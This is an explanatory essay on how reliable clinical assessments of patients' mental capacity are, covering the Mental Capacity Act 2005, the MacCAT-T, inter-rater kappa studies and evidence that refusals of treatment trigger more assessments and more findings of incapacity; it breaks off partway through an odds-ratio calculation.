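# How reliable mental capacity assessments are, and why refusals get questioned more than consent

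## What a capacity assessment is and how one comes about

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Doctors must respect a capable patient's decision to accept or refuse the treatment they offer, but someone else decides for a patient who lacks capacity. A capacity assessment is a deliberate check, by interview or with a standard instrument, of whether a patient has capacity for the decision she faces. Most patients never have one. Suppose a surgeon recommends the same below-knee amputation to two women of 75. Both have diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer, and both have become forgetful. They are equal in every mental ability that bears on the choice, so they would perform equally well on a capacity assessment. The first agrees, signs the form and has the operation without being assessed. The second says that she has lived long enough and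 wants to die with her body intact, and her doctor asks for an assessment of her capacity.

The woman who refuses comes from the opening case in Appelbaum (2007), *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*. In his version, her doctor of 15 years has reasons for concern besides the refusal, because she has grown more confused over the past year and now appears depressed. Those reasons would be equally good if she had consented.

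### The four abilities

The usual account of capacity goes back to the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) they listed four related skills that the legal standards include: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's own situation and its consequences, and reasoning with the information. (They wrote of "competence". Some authors keep that word for a court's ruling and "capacity" for a clinician's, but much of the literature uses the two interchangeably.)

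Communicating a choice is the simplest of the four abilities. A patient with locked-in syndrome who cannot move even an eyelid may understand everything but have no way to tell anyone what she wants. Other patients can speak but never reach a choice. *Revisiting Decision-Making Capacity*, an article in a journal for psychiatrists in training, describes a man of 58 with prostate cancer who received more information at each of three meetings over a month and still could not decide whether he wanted any treatment.

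Understanding means grasping what the doctor has said about the illness, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, and the likely result of doing nothing. Assessors usually test it by asking the patient to explain this in her own words. A patient does not understand if she has heard the explanation twice and still thinks the surgeon plans to clean the ulcer when he plans to amputate the leg.

Appreciation is harder to pin down. The patient has to believe that the facts apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the example of an elderly woman with dementia and gangrenous feet. She could repeat that her surgeons wanted to amputate and that they thought she might die otherwise, yet she kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. Assessors have to distinguish this kind of disbelief from disbelief with religious or cultural roots,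 such as a Christian Scientist's conviction that only prayer heals.

Reasoning is weighing options against each other in light of what one wants. A patient's reasoning is in doubt if, for example, she says she wants above all to live, refuses the one treatment likely to save her, and cannot connect the two when the doctor asks. The criterion concerns how she reaches her decision, so a strange decision can still meet it. The same article for trainees describes a 52-year-old woman who refuses surgery for breast cancer because she has spent 20 years trying to break into modelling and fears that an operation would ruin her chance. The article counts her as capable because she has a rationale, even if a far-fetched one. That conclusion is rather quick, because a rationale is some evidence of reasoning but shows little about whether she appreciates what the cancer will do to her.

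### The test in England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs these decisions in England and Wales, contains a similar list. Under the principles in its first section, professionals must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it (the presumption of capacity). They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to, and they may not treat her as unable to decide "merely because" she makes an unwise decision.

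Under section 2 of the Act, a person lacks capacity if she cannot make the decision in question at the time that matters because her mind or brain is impaired or is not working as it should. The cause may be temporary. Her age or appearance cannot establish incapacity, nor can a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. In legal proceedings, incapacity must be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

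Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if she lacks any one of four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to retain it, to use or weigh it in making the decision, and to communicate the decision by some means. It is enough that she can understand an explanation in simple language or with pictures, and she need only retain the information for a short time. The Act adds retention to Appelbaum and Grisso's list and has no separate heading for appreciation. To find that the woman with the gangrenous feet lacked capacity, an English assessor would have to argue that she could not understand, or could not use or weigh, what the surgeons had told her.

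The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding "one way or another", and of failing to decide. So the woman who accepts the amputation needs to understand what going without it would mean, just as the woman who declines it does. None of these three sections sets a different test for refusal than for consent.

Both the statute and the clinical literature treat capacity as specific to one decision at one time. *Revisiting Decision-Making Capacity* illustrates this with the case of a 62-year-old man who had chronic alcoholism and an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. An ethics consultant found that he lacked capacity to consent to surgery. After he recovered from the operation, a case manager reasoned that he belonged in a nursing home because he had been found to lack capacity. The same consultant then found that the man had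 capacity to decide to go home, and according to the article, the consultant was right both times.

In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, Fogal and Schwan distinguish two reasons why verdicts can differ like this. One is the content of the choice, since a patient may be able to reason about discharge plans but not about the goals of her care. The other is her circumstances, including how rested she is, how much time she has and what is distracting her. A person with moderate dementia may be more disoriented on a strange ward than at home, and a drug that makes someone drowsy wears off between doses. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends assessing people under the most favourable conditions.

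Patients can have each of the four abilities to a greater or lesser degree, but the verdict is all or nothing because somebody has to hold final authority over the decision, and that authority can't be partial. As Fogal and Schwan point out, each ability therefore needs a threshold, however vague, above which the patient has enough of it. Measuring ability cannot settle where that threshold belongs. Appelbaum thinks it should reflect a society's judgment about how to balance patients' autonomy against their protection. He also thinks that only people at the very bottom of the range should fall below it, though in practice the threshold may also rise with the risk of the decision.

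### From a doubt to a decision

An assessment starts with a trigger, meaning whatever causes someone to ask for one. The usual trigger is a refusal, but confusion can also be one, as can a patient repeatedly changing her mind. Without a trigger, the patient is presumed to have capacity, and the doctor's judgment that she can decide stays implicit.

In *TDB v London Borough of Haringey*, the council had assessed a man's needs for care and support without assessing his capacity. The first judge approved, citing the presumption of capacity and finding no cause for concern, but in 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the man's appeal. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), Lord Justice Baker held that whenever there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a qualified professional must assess it before the council completes its assessment of needs.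 He accepted that this might mean extra work and cost for councils. The case was about social care, but the website considers his remarks equally relevant to other professionals whose work may depend on someone's capacity. If that is right, a doctor who notices confusion in a patient who agrees with everything cannot simply rely on the presumption. The Act's Code of Practice is an uncertain guide here because it has not been updated since 2007. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* advises professionals to depart from it where later case law has superseded it.

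The interview comes next. The assessor first makes sure that the patient has received the information, if necessary by having the treating doctor go through it again while the assessor listens. The assessor then asks questions based on the four abilities, such as what she believes is wrong with her health, what she expects to happen without treatment, and how she reached her decision. Relatives and nurses may be able to add something. Appelbaum thinks that any doctor who knows the criteria can do this, that the treating doctor may have the advantage of knowing the patient, and that a psychiatrist can help in complicated cases. Because mental states fluctuate, he advises at least two evaluations at different times, where possible, before anyone concludes that a patient is incompetent, but he doesn't ask for a second evaluation before a conclusion that she is competent.

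If a patient is found to have capacity, her choice stands. Appelbaum therefore concludes that the 75-year-old woman may refuse the amputation if she can state her decision, understand her condition, appreciate that she will probably die without the operation, and weigh the options. Her depression and mild cognitive impairment do not rule out capacity.

If a patient is found to lack capacity, the first step is to look for a cause that doctors can remove. Fever, low oxygen or sedation may be clouding her thinking, and sometimes having a trusted friend in the room calms a patient enough for her to take the information in. If nothing restores her capacity, others decide for her. In the United States they look to any advance directive, and otherwise usually to the family, in an order that many states set by statute and that generally begins with the spouse. In England and Wales, whoever treats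 her must act in her best interests and take account of her past and present wishes, beliefs and values. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects carers from liability for acting without consent if they took reasonable steps to establish whether she had capacity and reasonably believed that she lacked it and that the treatment was in her best interests. A finding of incapacity makes it possible to treat a patient against her stated wishes, but doing so may still be a bad idea if the treatment depends on her cooperation or if she will need to trust her doctors later.

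An assessor can make two errors, overriding a capable patient or acting on the decision of an incapable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both as moral failures, because the first takes away someone's power to direct her own life and the second fails to protect someone who cannot decide. The second error can involve either a refusal or a consent. If doctors honour an incapable patient's refusal, she goes without treatment that she might have wanted had she been able to think it through. If they accept her consent, they operate without valid permission, which, as Appelbaum notes, exposes them to legal claims. The first error affects only patients whose capacity someone has doubted, while the second can also affect patients whom no one thought to assess.

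### Scoring abilities and measuring agreement

To study these errors, researchers need a more consistent measure than one doctor's impression. They most often use the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. The review *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* (2025) found it in 22 articles, more than any other instrument. In a structured interview of 15 to 20 minutes, a trained examiner explains a condition, normally the patient's own, and its possible treatments, then asks questions about each of the four abilities. Answers earn 2 points if adequate, 1 if partial and 0 if inadequate. The highest possible scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (2024) notes that the manual gives neither a total score nor a pass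 mark, so the examiner still has to judge from the scores and all the other evidence whether the patient has capacity.

Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi introduced the instrument in *The MacCAT-T* (1997). They tested it on 40 patients recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and on 40 matched people in the community without mental illness. As a group, the patients did significantly worse on understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the comparison group, which is a good reason not to infer incapacity from a diagnosis. The interview can also be used when a patient has not refused treatment. For *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (2026), researchers at two German university hospitals used it with patients who had consented to cancer treatment but had not yet begun it.

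When researchers compare clinicians' judgments with their own structured assessment, they use theirs as the reference assessment. Sensitivity is the share of incapable patients whom the clinicians identify as incapable, and specificity is the share of capable patients whom they identify as capable. Low sensitivity means that clinicians judge many incapable patients to be capable, and low specificity means that they judge many capable patients to be incapable. Both figures depend on the reference assessment, which can be wrong. Appelbaum concedes that there is no clear standard against which to measure a clinical finding of capacity.

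A different measure serves when researchers want to know whether two assessors agree, without supposing that either is right. Suppose both see the same 100 patients:

| | Second assessor: incapable | Second assessor: capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: incapable | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First assessor: capable | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 patients, so observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would have come about anyway. Had each of them picked 30 patients at random to call incapable, both would be expected to say "incapable" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the patients and "capable" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes a chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa, a statistic that goes back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes this part:

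$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Here the assessors achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Correcting for chance matters most when incapacity is rare. If two assessors each picked 5 patients in 100 at random as lacking capacity, they would be expected to agree on more than 90 of the 100, with a kappa of zero.

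The result also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025) describes a version that assumes each assessor decides by tossing a fair coin. Chance agreement is then 0.50, and the result for the same table is 0.60.

If the second assessor's column were the reference assessment, the first assessor's sensitivity would be 20 out of 30 (67%) and specificity 60 out of 70 (86%). Kappa alone can't show who is right, because it measures agreement. Two assessors who found incapacity in every patient who refused, and in nobody else, would reach a kappa of 1 even if they hadn't examined any of the patients' abilities.

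## How far assessors agree about the same patient

Doctors who watch the same recorded interview often disagree about whether the patient has capacity, at least when the patient has mild dementia. Researchers who interview hospital patients with a structured instrument mostly agree. The kappas in these studies range from 0.14, hardly better than chance, to more than 0.9. Much of that range probably comes from differences in which patients took part and how the researchers set up the comparison, so no single figure describes how reliable capacity assessment is in general.

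### Doctors watching the same recordings

The lowest group figure for agreement comes from Marson (1997), *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease*. Marson's team asked 45 older people, 16 healthy and 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease, a standard set of questions about consent to treatment and filmed their answers. Five doctors from a university medical centre then independently watched every tape and judged each person competent or incompetent. The doctors worked in geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine or neurology, and all had experience assessing people with dementia. Nobody told them who had a diagnosis.

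The doctors agreed 98% of the time about the healthy group but only 56% of the time about the patients with Alzheimer's disease. Tossing coins would have produced 50% agreement. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, which is not significantly different from zero, and seven of the ten pairs of doctors differed significantly in their verdicts. All five doctors had seen and heard the same answers, so the disagreement must have come from how they judged them.

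Marson gives a kappa of 1.00 for the healthy group, which is hard to reconcile with 98% agreement because a standard kappa reaches 1 only when agreement is complete. Five doctors judging 16 people produce 80 verdicts. If one of the 80 had been "incompetent", pairs of doctors would have agreed 97.5% of the time on average, but a standard kappa would have been about zero, since chance alone would produce nearly all of that agreement. The percentage is the safer figure here, and it means only that experienced doctors seldom doubt healthy people's capacity.

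A few years later, Marson (2000), in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, gave doctors more guidance. Ten healthy older people and 21 patients with Alzheimer's disease each discussed two made-up medical problems, a tumour and a heart condition, which produced 62 tapes. Five doctors from the same specialties watched them all. For each tape, they first decided whether the person met each of several legal standards, such as understanding the treatment situation or giving rational reasons for a choice, and then gave their own judgment of the person's competency.

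This time the doctors' own verdicts on the Alzheimer's patients agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Among the separate standards, kappa was 0.57 for understanding and 0.39 for rational reasons. Percentage agreement ranged from 67% on whether the patient appreciated the consequences of the choice to 84% on whether the patient had shown a choice at all. But showing a choice isn't among the standards on which Marson found agreement significantly above chance. Presumably most of the patients could name an option, so two doctors would usually have agreed on that point whatever they thought of the rest.

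The rise in agreement from 0.14 in 1997 to 0.48 in the later study can't be credited to the legal standards alone, because the patients and the interview also differed, and no second group of doctors judged the same tapes without the standards. All the patients in 1997 had mild disease, whereas 11 of the 21 in the later study had moderate disease, and some of those were probably easy to recognise as incapable. Marson takes the improvement as a sign that knowing the standards makes doctors more consistent. That is still plausible, particularly as the doctors' own verdicts followed their judgments of understanding and reasoning most closely.

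A much larger comparison, published in 2011, points to a similar level of agreement. Five experienced consultation psychiatrists, who advise on patients in other hospital departments, judged 555 taped interviews from a study of 188 people with Alzheimer's disease. The interviews concerned three decisions: appointing someone to make choices about research on the person's behalf, joining a trial of a new drug, and joining a trial of brain surgery. Kappas ranged from 0.17 to 0.64 for pairs of psychiatrists and from 0.40 to 0.45 for the whole group.

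One cause of the disagreement was that some of the psychiatrists were stricter than others. Two assessors can rank patients in the same order and still disagree about everyone who falls between their two thresholds. The psychiatrists were also only moderately consistent when they judged the same interview again, which limits how well they could have agreed with anyone else. They were fairly new to assessing decisions about joining research, so they might agree somewhat better on ordinary treatment decisions. But Marson's figure for treatment decisions, 0.48, is not much higher.

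Disagreement doesn't seem to come from a few careless or inexperienced assessors. In another experiment, 99 clinicians each watched a taped interview about one of two possible trials, a drug trial or a neurosurgical one. Clinicians who watched the same scenario still disagreed considerably, and their characteristics did not explain why.

### Higher agreement with structured interviews

Okai, Owen and colleagues (2007), in *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, reached a much more positive conclusion. In five of the 37 papers they reviewed, two or more raters used the same structured or semi-structured interview to decide whether psychiatric patients had capacity. The kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, with a median of 0.81. They point out that cardiologists reading exercise electrocardiograms and radiologists reading mammograms agree less than this.

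Five studies is a small number, and two of them came from the same research group and used similar samples. In most of the five, the raters judged a recording or transcript of a single interview. Okai and colleagues also left out studies that dealt only with dementia, the condition in which Marson had found such poor agreement. The median of 0.81 doesn't contradict Marson's 0.14, because the two figures describe different patients.

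One of the five studies is more informative than the others because two people interviewed each patient separately. At the Maudsley Hospital in London, two researchers interviewed the same 55 patients, one to seven days apart, soon after they were admitted to psychiatric wards. Each researcher used the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and neither told the other her verdict until both had finished. They agreed on 91% of the patients, with a kappa of 0.82. One judged that 24 patients lacked capacity, and the other judged that 25 did.

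Their scores on the separate parts of the MacCAT-T agreed less closely. Kappas that counted near misses as partial agreement were 0.71 for appreciation, 0.65 for understanding, 0.54 for reasoning and only 0.33 for expressing a choice. The two researchers could evidently differ over how well a patient had reasoned and still reach the same verdict on capacity. The patients may have changed a little in the days between interviews, which makes the agreement on verdicts more impressive.

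Three psychiatrists and a psychologist then read the Maudsley transcripts. When they had only the transcripts of one researcher's interviews, the mean kappa among the four of them and that researcher was 0.60. With the other researcher's transcripts, they also received summaries of about 200 words describing why the patient had come into hospital, any earlier psychiatric care and any risk of harm, and the mean kappa rose to 0.84. The panel had already practised on a full set of transcripts by then, so the summaries may not explain the whole increase.

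Agreement can also be high outside psychiatry. In *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues (2007) interviewed 40 acute general medical inpatients with the MacCAT-T and a second capacity interview, then asked a panel of experts to judge the transcripts. The mean kappa was 0.76.

The highest agreement figures come from raters who scored answers. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013), three consultant psychiatrists each interviewed 13 of 39 psychiatric inpatients and scored recordings of the other 26. Their scores for the four abilities had intraclass correlations between 0.96 and 1, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, psychiatrists trained in the instruments jointly interviewed secure hospital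 patients and reached a kappa above 0.946.

The MacCAT-T has no pass mark, though, so a score alone doesn't settle whether a patient has capacity. *Determining when impairment constitutes incapacity for informed consent in schizophrenia research* reports that researchers had no evidence-based method for turning such scores into a yes or no. Raters can all give an answer 1 point out of 2 and still disagree about whether a patient who scores like that should decide for herself. Bilanakis and colleagues did not ask their raters to make that judgement.

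### What accounts for the gap

Shared recordings may raise agreement, because they remove every difference in how assessors ask questions and follow up the answers. But they can't explain why some studies found so much more agreement than others. The doctors who disagreed so often about Alzheimer's patients were watching shared recordings, and the Maudsley researchers reached 0.82 without one.

Agreement on a ward could be lower than agreement about a recorded interview, because two doctors who see the same patient on different days may ask different questions and give different explanations, and one may get on with her better than the other. The Maudsley researchers expected much of the variation in ordinary practice to come from these differences.

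The Italian study *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* comes closer to such conditions. A psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a medico-legal doctor separately held unstructured interviews with outpatients with schizophrenia and rated four abilities from 0 to 100. Correlations between pairs of specialists ranged from −0.01 to 0.65. The forensic psychiatrist and the medico-legal doctor disagreed most on three of the four abilities, although one might expect their training in these matters to be the most similar.

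These low correlations probably exaggerate how much the specialists disagreed. Each specialist simulated a clinical situation from their own field, so the anaesthetist and the geriatrician asked about different decisions, and a patient might deserve a high rating from one and a low rating from the other. The patients were also clinically stable and had passed a screening test for cognitive impairment. When patients are all fairly similar in ability, correlations fall even if the raters are no worse at their job. However, the correlations could also hide some disagreement, because they don't measure differences in strictness. If one doctor always gave 20 points less than another, their ratings would still correlate perfectly.

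Shared criteria and training probably explain part of the gap. The two Maudsley interviewers used the same instrument on the same project, whereas Marson's doctors in 1997 had no specific legal standard to apply. But the Maudsley panel only briefly discussed the legal definition before starting, and its members still agreed moderately well from transcripts alone.

The panel members had all applied the same definition to the same transcripts. When they later met to discuss the patients they had disagreed about, it became clear that the definition didn't specify how consistent a patient's reasoning or insight had to be. Some members were satisfied if a patient had reasoned well at some point in the interview and the final decision roughly fitted that reasoning. Others thought that anything beyond trivial inconsistency showed a lack of capacity. They split in the same way over patients whose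 recognition of their illness came and went. Some counted a brief moment of insight as enough, while others counted the fluctuation as an impairment.

The mix of patients may matter more than either training or the interview. Suppose that two assessors always agree about clear cases and that each tosses a coin over every borderline patient. Their skill never changes, but the 100 patients they see do:

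| Clearly capable | Clearly incapable | Borderline | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 60% | 0.20 |

Agreement is 90% in both the top and middle rows, but kappa drops by almost half in the middle row. The middle row has no clearly incapable patients, and each assessor answers "capable" for 90 patients in 100, so chance alone would give 82% agreement, compared with 50% in the top row. Most patients in the bottom row are borderline, and both agreement and kappa are low.

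The Maudsley sample may have resembled the top row. Nearly half of the patients lacked capacity, and more than half had a psychotic illness, so there were probably many clear cases of both capacity and incapacity. Marson's 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease may have been more like the bottom row. Nobody knows how many patients in either study were borderline, but case mix alone could produce a gap about as wide as the one between 0.82 and 0.14. The difference between the two kappas is therefore not good evidence that one set of assessors was more competent.

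### Borderline patients

There is some direct evidence that assessors disagree most about patients with intermediate abilities. Raymont and colleagues divided their 40 medical patients into those the panel unanimously thought capable, those it unanimously thought incapable, and those it disagreed about. The patients unanimously thought capable were more cognitively intact, more likely to live independently, and better on every part of both capacity interviews than those unanimously thought incapable. The disputed patients fell between these two groups.

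That is reassuring, because it suggests that the panel was responding to something real about the patients. It also means that a high average kappa is least informative about borderline patients, for whom an assessment matters most. Almost any assessor will reach the same verdict on a patient who can't follow a sentence, or on one who explains her illness and options perfectly, but the verdict on a borderline patient may depend on which doctor is on duty. At the Maudsley, the raters still disagreed about two of the 55 patients even with the summaries, and a discussion that included a lawyer did not produce unanimity about either.

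Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, put a single difficult patient before 223 physicians who treat eating disorders. All of them read the same description of someone with anorexia who refused treatment. Their verdicts were as follows:

| | Full capacity | Diminished capacity | No capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (53 physicians) | 6 (11%) | 35 (66%) | 12 (23%) |
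| United Kingdom (85) | 12 (14%) | 46 (54%) | 27 (32%) |
| United States (85) | 13 (15%) | 42 (49%) | 30 (35%) |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, and they were much smaller than the disagreements among physicians within each country. Two physicians picked at random from the 223 would agree about 57% of the time on whether this patient lacked capacity, almost the same as the figure for Marson's doctors assessing patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. The percentages are rough because only a quarter of the Japanese physicians Takimoto approached replied, and a survey company collected the British and American answers online until it had enough.

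Physicians in the United States and Japan did differ over whether to respect the patient's refusal. Among those who thought she had at least some capacity, 37 of 55 in the United States would have respected it, but only 7 of 41 in Japan. Two assessors can therefore agree about a patient's capacity and still treat her differently, particularly if "diminished" capacity could justify either decision.

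### Agreement and accuracy

Low agreement limits how accurate assessors can be. If each patient either has capacity or lacks it, then whenever two assessors disagree, one of them is wrong. At Marson's 56% agreement rate, two doctors would disagree about 44 of every 100 patients. Between them they would make at least 44 errors, an average of at least 22 each, whichever doctor was right in each case.

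High agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Two assessors who agree about 91% of patients must make at least 9 errors per 100 patients between them, but they may make many more, because they can both be wrong about the same patient. If there is no fact about whether some borderline patients have capacity, assessments of those patients can't be right or wrong, and agreement about them shows only that the assessors share a convention.

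The anorexia survey shows how agreement and accuracy can differ. Takimoto asked the physicians what they considered important when assessing patients with anorexia. Of the British and American physicians who found no capacity, 77% gave weight to "psychopathological values", compared with 57% of those who found at least some capacity. Psychopathological values are those that the illness has produced and that recovery could change, such as a distorted view of body weight. Physicians who found at least some capacity were more likely to stress the ability to express a choice (73% against 58%).

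Critics of the MacCAT-T complain that it pays little attention to values. If they are right that a value that comes from the illness can undermine capacity, two trained interviewers could score a patient identically, agree that she has capacity, and both be mistaken. If the critics are wrong, the physicians who agree that she lacks capacity are mistaken instead.

The Maudsley summaries raise a similar problem. Knowing why a patient was in hospital may have helped the panel to make sense of odd answers, and so to judge capacity more accurately as well as agree more often. But the summaries also mentioned the risk of harm to the patient or others. If the raters tended to find incapacity whenever a patient sounded dangerous, their kappa would have risen without their judging the patient's abilities any better. The mean kappa of 0.84 fits either explanation, and the Maudsley researchers acknowledged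 that they could not say whether their verdicts were valid. Okai and colleagues likewise accept that formal assessments may be reliable and still produce too many findings of incapacity.

### Patients who consent and patients who refuse

None of these studies appears to have measured agreement separately for patients who accepted treatment and patients who refused it. The physicians in the anorexia survey all read about a refusal, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have agreed more if the same patient had consented. The Maudsley figures combine all the patients who completed both interviews. Of the 127 patients the researchers approached, 39 declined to take part and staff judged another 10 too disturbed or unable to assent, so the sample may have underrepresented the patients most likely to refuse treatment.

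In their discussion afterwards, the Maudsley raters concluded that they had probably been biased towards finding capacity when a patient made the apparently "correct" decision and agreed to treatment. A bias shared by all the raters would make their verdicts more alike, so it could account for part of the high kappa.

It is hard to guess whether assessors would agree more about patients who consent or patients who refuse. They might examine a refusal more closely and find small inconsistencies on which strict and lenient assessors would disagree. Or they might all be wary of refusals and so agree more often. If assessors found nearly all consenting patients capable, percentage agreement would be high but kappa could still be close to zero, as the arithmetic for Marson's healthy group shows. A useful study would have to report both figures and how many patients in each group the assessors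 found incapable.

A German trial now under way will add evidence on agreement between professions. Athanasiadi, Thyrian and colleagues (*Project DECIDE II*, 2025) plan to recruit 150 people with dementia or a milder cognitive disorder by January 2027 and to offer some of them help with planning future care. Specially trained nurses will assess whether participants have the capacity to make an advance directive. A doctor or psychotherapist will then judge recordings of the same interviews, and a third assessor will hear the recording if the two disagree. In a separate online study, nursing professionals will judge a written case of mild dementia, and the researchers will compare their judgments with those of doctors or psychotherapists.

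In earlier work with the same interview, raters agreed on more than 80% of the scores for each item and on every overall verdict, although perfect agreement on the verdicts means little without knowing how many participants lacked capacity. The trial is also unlikely to reveal much about refusal, because its protocol calls for a standardised capacity assessment when participants decide to make an advance directive. If they decide against making any, the nurse only records the decision.

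## How refusal prompts an assessment and goes with a finding of incapacity

Patients who refuse treatment are more likely to have their capacity assessed than patients who consent, and assessors are also more likely to conclude that they lack it. It is much less clear whether the refusal itself influences the assessor's conclusion. Doctors don't refer every patient who refuses, and they may refer mainly those who already seem confused. If so, even a fair assessor would find that many of them lack capacity.

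### Which patients doctors refer

In 2004 Ranjith and Hotopf published *Refusing treatment – please see*, an analysis of a year's capacity referrals to a liaison psychiatry service, the team that advises a general hospital's other departments. There were only 35 referrals, usually made because a patient had refused treatment.

*Psychiatric Evaluation of Mental Capacity in the General Hospital* (2009) covers 97 patients at New York Presbyterian Hospital whose capacity ward doctors had asked psychiatrists to evaluate. The psychiatrists filled in a questionnaire after each consultation during three periods between 2003 and 2006. Of the 97 patients, 62 (64%) were refusing a procedure or medication, threatening to leave against medical advice, or both. Another five were refusing to go to a nursing home. Most of the other requests concerned discharge planning, do-not-resuscitate orders or miscellaneous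 questions. There was no category for patients who had simply accepted the recommended treatment. In five earlier reports, including Ranjith and Hotopf's, refusals and threats to leave made up a smaller share of requests, averaging 44% and ranging from 26% to 83%.

Cancer hospitals show a similar pattern. *Decisional Capacity Determination in Patients With Cancer* cites a review in which refusal was the most common reason for a capacity consultation, and notes that doctors seldom request one when a patient consents. McFarland, Alici and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of decision-making capacity in 97 hospitalized patients with cancer*, sorted requests into uncertainty, refusal and emergency. A consenting patient who seemed muddled could presumably come under uncertainty. MDedge's guidance for clinicians, *Assessing decision making capacity*, includes hasty consent to a risky treatment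 among four situations that lead to a consultation, but describes it as the rarest, probably because doctors seldom question a decision that matches their own advice.

How much a refusal raises a patient's chance of being assessed depends on how many patients refuse, as well as on the share of requests that involve a refusal. If 1 in 10 of the New York inpatients had refused something or threatened to leave, and they accounted for 64% of the capacity requests, doctors would have been 16 times as likely to refer one of them as to refer any other inpatient. If 1 in 5 had, the figure would be about seven. The true proportion is unknown, but the effect would disappear only if nearly two-thirds of all inpatients had refused something or threatened to leave.

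Agreement can also end an assessment that has already begun. In *Assessment of decisional capacity*, Boettger, Bergman and colleagues reviewed 336 capacity consultations at Bellevue Hospital, also in New York. If a patient agreed to the recommended treatment during the process, they recorded the assessment as "not indicated". They put 55 consultations in that category, and in 48 of them, explaining the medical situation to the patient had been enough. Many of these patients had probably misunderstood something, and correcting that with a clear explanation is good medicine. But a patient who gives in isn't necessarily more capable than before, and these patients never received a finding on their capacity.

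Some psychiatrists deliberately consider capacity only if a patient keeps refusing treatment. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 experienced liaison psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand. One described seeing people who had harmed themselves and were refusing emergency care. This psychiatrist first tries to understand the crisis, and returns to capacity if the person still refuses. If the person now accepts treatment, the psychiatrist said, "a capacity framework is not required here".

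Staff on psychiatric wards often record no capacity assessment. Brown, Tulloch and colleagues (2013), in *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, searched the electronic records of 17,744 admissions to a South London mental health trust between 2006 and 2010. Staff had documented a capacity assessment in 1,732 (9.8%). The search could find only assessments written up using the word "capacity", so the true number is probably higher.

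The proportion was 4% for informal patients, who are in hospital without being detained, and about 14% for patients detained under the two main sections of the Mental Health Act. Detained patients are more likely to have objected to being in hospital, so the gap is consistent with objections prompting assessments. But detained patients are also likely to be more ill, and the Act requires an assessment in some cases, such as when medication continues beyond three months. Brown and colleagues leave open whether staff are more likely to assess a patient who refuses.

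Refusal does not always lead to a documented capacity assessment. In *Improving Capacity Assessments for Treatment Refusal in Psychiatry*, Fundira, Jalloh and Krishnan (2026) audited the records of 18 psychiatric inpatients. Five had refused a physical examination, an electrocardiogram or blood tests on admission, and staff had not documented a capacity assessment for any of them. Five patients are too few to show how common this is.

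In their audit, Fundira and colleagues checked for capacity assessments only where a patient had refused, and included as context the 13 patients who accepted everything. If one of those 13 had agreed to a blood test without knowing what it was for, the audit would not have counted the missing assessment as a failure. A hospital that followed this standard could easily improve its score without ever assessing a patient who agreed.

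Other factors besides refusal affect who gets referred. In *Racial Disparities in Psychiatric Decisional Capacity Consultations*, Black patients accounted for 43% of capacity consultations but only 18% of admissions. Yet the proportion of patients whom psychiatrists judged incapable did not differ by race, so a characteristic can be strongly related to who is assessed but not to the verdict. The equal proportions don't rule out biased assessments, because if doctors had referred Black patients on weaker grounds than other patients, accurate assessors should have found a higher proportion of them capable.

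### Seventy-two assessments at a London hospital

Spencer, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Capacity in vacuo*, compared the verdicts on patients who agreed and patients who did not. They reviewed all 949 adult referrals to the liaison psychiatry team at King's College Hospital in November 2011, February 2013 and July 2013. They counted any statement in the notes that a patient had or lacked capacity as an assessment, and found 72 (7.6% of referrals). The patient was judged to have capacity in half of these.

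| | Lacked capacity | Had capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the proposed intervention | 6 (19%) | 26 (81%) | 32 |
| Did not agree | 30 (75%) | 10 (25%) | 40 |

The odds of incapacity were 30 to 10 among patients who did not agree, and 6 to 26 among those who did:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{30/10}{6/26} = 13$$

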